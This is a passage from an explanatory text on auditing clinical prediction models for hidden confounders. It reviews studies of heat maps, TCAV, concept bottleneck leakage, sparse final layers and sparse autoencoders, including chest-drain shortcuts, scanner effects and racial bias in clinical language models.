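Asthma lowers the risk score by 0.20, about as much as in the pneumonia records, but an auditor couldn't see this from any single weight. Each feature probably also responds to other things, such as age or fever. An auditor who distrusted the largest weight and set it to zero would change the asthma effect from −0.20 to +0.08 without learning that asthma affected the score.

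An auditor with asthma labels can recover the total. They measure how far each feature shifts between otherwise similar patients with and without asthma, multiply each shift $\delta_j$ by the weight $w_j$, and add up the products:

$$\text{effect of asthma} = \sum_j w_j \delta_j$$

An auditor who does not suspect asthma could not discover it by printing every feature and weight, because the list would have no entry for it.

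The weights are also partly arbitrary, much like the disease terms in the pneumonia model. Write the features as a list *z* and the weights as a list *w*. For any invertible matrix *A*, a network could compute the mixed features *Az* and compensate in its weights:

$$w^\top z = (A^{-\top} w)^\top (A z)$$

Mixing the learned features can change all the weights while leaving every prediction the same. Earlier layers limit which mixtures a real network can produce, but the training objective does not require asthma to have its own feature.

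### Planted confounders

Explanation methods are hard to test on a real clinical network because nobody has a full list of the signals the network uses. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore planted signals themselves. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of dogs (to identify the breed). The signals were a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a striped pattern and a blurred background. They added a signal to the training images of only one class, such as children before puberty, so that it predicted that class.

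They then checked whether each network had learned the signal. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes, then counted how many the network reassigned to the class the signal marked. A network counted as flawed if it reassigned more than 85% of these images and as clean if it reassigned fewer than 10%.

The study covered three kinds of explanation: heat maps, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affected a given prediction.

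Heat maps worked fairly well for a visible signal that the user already suspected. When the flawed hand networks received tagged images, the maps resembled an ideal map of the tag alone, with similarity scores between 0.65 and 0.81. Adebayo's group treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. But the maps also highlighted the tag in clean networks that did not rely on it, scoring between 0.46 and 0.61. No heat-map method reliably revealed the blur.

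To imitate a user who does not know the signal, Adebayo and colleagues compared flawed and clean networks on images without it. If the two networks' maps look alike, the user gets no warning. For the tag on hand X-rays, one method gave very similar maps (0.75). The other three scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so their maps did change. The researchers still conclude that the methods fail to reveal unknown signals. That conclusion is reasonable for most audits, since an auditor usually has one network and no clean copy to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about some explanation methods, but its test also relies on comparing flawed networks with clean ones.

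TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them by name. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, the results for flawed and clean networks were statistically indistinguishable. A doctor who left asthma off the list of concepts to test would likewise be unable to tell a flawed pneumonia model from a clean one.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. Ratings ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants had been warned about possible misleading signals and others had not. The study reports these median ratings, not the share of people who found the signal:

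| What participants saw | Clean network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people without a warning somewhat more cautious about the flawed network, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training images also gave the clean network a 3. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV leaned towards rejecting the flawed network.

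Real confounders can be as hard to see as the planted blur. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) built a set of breast MRI scans in which they deliberately made misleading signals predict the diagnosis. They picked the signals from over 100 recorded properties of the patients, machines and scanning procedures. The two strongest, which the search could find because they had been recorded, were the strength of the scanner's magnetic field and the orientation of the image. Field strength affects the whole image, so a heat map has no particular spot to highlight.

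### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has names built in. One part of the network, *g*, turns the input *x* into predicted values for a list of concepts that people have labelled in the training data. Another part, *f*, predicts the outcome from those values. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes this as

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

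If asthma is one of the listed concepts and *f* is an additive model, the doctor again has an asthma graph and only one single-variable graph to check per concept. The pattern would then be as visible as it was in the GA2M.

However, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that experts or language models choose the concepts before training begins. Someone therefore has to think of asthma in advance. A list of concepts for diagnosing a collapsed lung would probably contain signs of the disease and might well omit the chest drain.

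A signal left off the list of concepts can still affect the prediction, because the predicted concept values can carry extra information. Suppose the list includes "edge of the collapsed lung visible" but has no concept for a drain. The network gives the lung-edge concept a probability of 0.90 when there is no drain and 0.99 when there is one. A doctor would read both as "yes", but on the log-odds scale the values are 2.2 and 4.6. If the final part of the model gives this concept a weight of 0.5, the drain adds 1.2 to the score for a collapsed lung, which more than triples the odds.

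Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it with mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the outcome *Y* if its predicted value $\hat C_i$ carries more of it than the true value $C_i$:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

A predicted concept can also leak information about other concepts. In the pneumonia case, a bottleneck that included wheezing but not asthma as a concept could shift the wheezing values slightly for patients with asthma. The doctor would see a plausible wheezing graph, but asthma would still lower the predicted risk. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classifies leakage as a form of shortcut learning and warns that people can no longer read a leaking concept's value as the probability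 that the concept is present.

Measuring leakage only partly solves the problem. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four bottleneck designs, with one training run each. Leakage, measured as extra information about the outcome, was 0.052 for the standard design, 0.098 and 0.108 for two variants, and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scored low because it predicts the outcome from the image rather than from its concepts. An auditor who relied on the leakage score would therefore have picked the model whose named concepts mattered least. The score also cannot show whether the extra information concerns a drain, a scanner or a real sign of disease.

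A partial remedy is to round every predicted concept to "yes" or "no" before the final step, as in the "hard" bottlenecks that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. In the lung-edge example, 0.90 and 0.99 would both become "yes", so the drain would no longer affect the prediction. A network that learns its concepts and the outcome together could still pass some information by pushing borderline cases toward "yes" or "no". Rounding also would not correct the low weight on asthma, even if the model predicted that concept perfectly, because the weight comes from the outcomes in the records.

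### Sparse final layers

Another approach keeps the learned features but reduces how many the final layer uses. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) refitted a trained network's final layer with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. This cut the number of features used by a 1,000-class image classifier from 2,048 per class to between 20 and 30, while accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%. Classifiers of toxic online comments used fewer than ten.

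Reading only the largest weights of the original layer is a poor substitute for using a sparse layer. With only its ten largest weights per class, the original image classifier was right 58.5% of the time, while the sparse one reached 69.8%. Much of the original network's behaviour therefore came from features outside the top ten.

The sparse features still had no names, so the researchers had to name them. For text, they made word clouds of the words that activated each feature. For images, they showed paid online workers pictures that strongly activated a feature and asked what the pictures had in common. The workers could describe a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse network than for the original. In a separate test, people saw five features of an unnamed class and chose which of three images the network would match best to that class. They were right 63% of the time with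 the sparse network and 36% with the original. Guessing would give 33%.

The toxic-comment result is the closest to the asthma finding. An earlier network had associated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities with toxicity, and its developers had trained a new version to remove this bias. In the sparse version of the new network, identity words made up 43% of the word clouds for features that indicated a comment was *not* toxic, so the new training had reversed the bias instead of removing it. Adding the word "christianity" to comments that the sparse network had correctly classified as toxic changed the classification 74.4% of the time. The unsparsified network also classified 62.2% of the comments as non-toxic after the same additions, so the fault was not just a product of the refitting.

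Wong and colleagues found a wrong sign that they could not easily see in the original layer. They were not completely surprised, because they already knew that identity words had caused problems in this family of models. The researchers studying the image network had no such hint when they noticed that it used chain-link fences to recognize baseball players and water to recognize snorkels. Pasting fences or water into other pictures changed the network's predictions.

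The method has two weaknesses for a pattern like asthma. Like the greedy additive models in Chang's comparison, it can neglect a feature that matters only to a small group. It also relies on workers to judge whether a pattern is part of the object or its surroundings. This works for a fence behind a baseball player, but it could miss a misleading effect of asthma, because asthma is a property of the patient.

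### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to find better features inside a trained network without using any labels. It is a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity *x* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

Here *b* is a fixed starting point, each $d_k$ is a pattern of activity, and $z_k$ is how strongly that pattern is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and forces most $z_k$ to be zero, which is meant to make each pattern match one concept.

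In the three-feature example, the dictionary might learn the pattern (0.6, −0.4, 0.5) and use it for patients with asthma. The final layer's weight on that pattern would be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × (−0.4) + (−0.2) × 0.5 = −0.20. This would recover the asthma term as a single number, even though nobody had looked for it.

Detection depends on the dictionary having one entry for asthma. *Glyph* (2026), which builds dictionaries of 8,192 features from medical images, reports and laboratory results, describes how some autoencoders tend to learn only narrow features and miss broader concepts. An asthma effect might then be split among entries for inhalers, childhood asthma and wheezing at night, each with a small weight.

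#### Removing gender from a job classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could correct a classifier by inspecting such features. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using short biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. Gender therefore predicted profession perfectly, and the labels did not indicate which of the two the classifier should learn.

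The researchers traced the classifier's accuracy to 67 features and read them all by hand, using example texts and the words that each feature affected. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to the job and switched them off. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Correct job | Output matches gender | Correct job in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
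| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Predicts through named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If the classifier ignored gender, the middle column would be 50%. Reading and removing features came close to 50% and did better than a form of concept bottleneck. The researchers tried the same procedure with the network's original units but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

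Marks and colleagues argue that their method works even if nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance. Their experiment only partly supports this, because they built the gender confounder into the data themselves. Gender is also an easy signal to recognize and judge irrelevant. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that whatever the autoencoders fail to capture stays unreadable.

#### Chest drains and other marks on X-rays

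The most relevant medical test is by Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They looked for the familiar chest-drain shortcut without giving the reader any drain labels. Their training set had 1,152 X-rays, half showing a collapsed lung with a drain and half showing neither. They kept the 120 of the autoencoder's 12,288 features that best separated the two halves.

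A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then described each feature and scored it from 0 to 10. When told to look for tubes, drains, catheters and lines, it gave 24 features a score of 8 or more. It flagged 38 when told to look more broadly for cues that are not evidence of a collapsed lung. These included heart monitor leads, text printed on the images, and image borders, as well as drains.

The researchers used the flagged features to choose which directions in the network's activity to suppress, then penalized a new classifier for relying on those directions. Without the penalty, the classifier's accuracy was 33.3% in the worst of the four groups (with or without a collapsed lung, with or without a drain). Training on balanced data raised the worst-group accuracy to 56.0%, and several versions that used Claude's flags matched or exceeded that. Each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient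 changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

This discovery was not fully blind. The broader instructions still mentioned medical equipment as something to look for. Claude saw no drain labels, but the researchers used them to assemble the 600 images on which they turned its flags into directions, with 150 images for each combination of drain and disease. A hospital that had never thought of drains could not assemble that set. The extra findings, such as heart-monitor leads and borders, are better evidence that the method can reveal signals nobody had labelled.

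#### Scanner differences in cancer images

Removing an unwanted signal can be hard even with labels for it. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) studied a network that predicts from tissue images whether prostate cancer will return within five years. They had two versions of 8,141 tissue samples, with different scans, and trained a simple classifier to tell the versions apart using 3,840 autoencoder features. They used the classifier's weights to rank the features by how strongly they indicated one of the scans.

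Switching off the top 256 features raised the average AUC on the two familiar kinds of image from 0.684 to 0.696, but most of that gain came from using the autoencoder rather than from switching features off. On four unfamiliar kinds, the best result required switching off 3,500 features and leaving only 340. This raised the average AUC only from 0.614 to 0.622, and the AUC for unusually thin tissue slices fell from 0.605 to 0.586. Witte and colleagues also found that many of the "scanner" features responded to the same tissue in both versions. These results suggest that scanner information was not confined to a few separate features.

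#### Race in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used autoencoders with about 16,000 features to look for features that predict a patient's race in two of Google's Gemma 2 language models. They gave the models discharge summaries from Black and white patients and compared the features with each patient's recorded race. Although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, the best single feature predicted it with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

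The researchers used race labels to find the feature, then read the text that activated it to learn what else it responded to. It responded to "African American" and to conditions that are more common in Black patients, as well as to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When they artificially strengthened the feature, the share of patients whom the models judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 and 80 percentage points. Strengthening the features for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason, so a doctor reading them would have missed the effect.

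The automatic names needed correction. A public database listed one feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in clinical notes it responded to heart-valve replacements. Another, listed as highway development, concerned dialysis and blood vessels, probably because of words like "bypass". The wrong names had come from general text, and the researchers had another language model rename the features using clinical text. The pneumonia model's chest-pain variable, by contrast, had misled readers even though clinicians had named it.

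Switching off race features helped in a simple task. When the smaller model generated descriptions of patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black, and switching off the main race feature reduced this to 46%. In more realistic tasks, such as estimating a patient's risk from a hospital record, the researchers switched off seven features in one model and nine in the other. This changed how strongly the models favored "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9%, and in three of five tests the difference between Black and white patients did not change. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tests, but overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

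Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in realistic notes, the models mix information about race with clinical concepts. If so, an auditor would have to check whether a seemingly clinical feature was a proxy for race, a check that named features should have made unnecessary.

### Reading more features than doctors can

The strongest argument for sparse autoencoders is that they can find patterns nobody thought to look for. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did no better than simpler methods, or did worse, at detecting concepts the researchers had chosen in advance. They argue that these results are weak evidence about finding unknown concepts, because the simpler methods only work when the concept is specified beforehand. Among the uses they propose is finding misleading correlations in medical prediction models. An auditor who already suspects the asthma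 pattern should therefore use asthma labels and an ordinary comparison, since a sparse autoencoder is worth using only for patterns that nobody suspects.

Automatic labelling makes large dictionaries practical. A language model compares inputs that activate a feature strongly with inputs that do not, and proposes a description. A check then measures how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other examples. At one minute per feature, a doctor would need about 205 hours to read the 12,288 features in Fel's dictionary. A language model could describe all of them and leave the doctor a short list. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) also gives each feature a name from a large vocabulary, then uses the named features as a concept bottleneck. This removes the need to choose concepts in advance, though a feature can only get a good name if the vocabulary contains one.

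Learned features could also reveal patterns that no additive model of the pneumonia file could show. The GA2M had no pregnancy graph, for example, but a network trained on doctors' notes might learn a pregnancy feature, and a dictionary might include an entry for it with a suspiciously protective weight. The notes might also mention intensive care or how long a patient had been ill before coming to hospital, which could help explain a strange pattern as well as expose it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on unlabeled medical images contain anatomical structure that autoencoders can turn into features people can describe. This makes it more plausible that learned features could reveal such patterns, although finding anatomy is easier than finding a confounder.

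Filtering the features before anyone reviews them could still remove small effects. Fel's group kept the 1% of features that best separated the two diagnoses. This suits a drain present in every positive image, but it would probably exclude a feature that shifts the risk score by 0.20 in a minority of patients. Reviewing every feature avoids this problem, but it produces a much longer list of descriptions, some of them wrong.

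The test also has to be blind to show that unknown patterns get noticed, and none of the four autoencoder studies was blind. The closest equivalent to Adebayo's blinded test would give doctors descriptions and weights from several networks, some flawed and some clean, without telling them what kind of flaw to expect.

Even a perfect description of a feature might not expose the asthma pattern, because most of these studies asked whether a feature was relevant. Gender is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse, and a drain is not evidence that a lung has collapsed, but asthma is relevant to the danger of pneumonia. A doctor or language model would therefore probably approve a feature called "asthma". To catch the problem, they would also need to expect a positive weight and see that it was negative. An autoencoder can supply that weight when a single entry captures asthma. When several entries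 share the effect, the reader must already suspect that they belong together in order to add them up.
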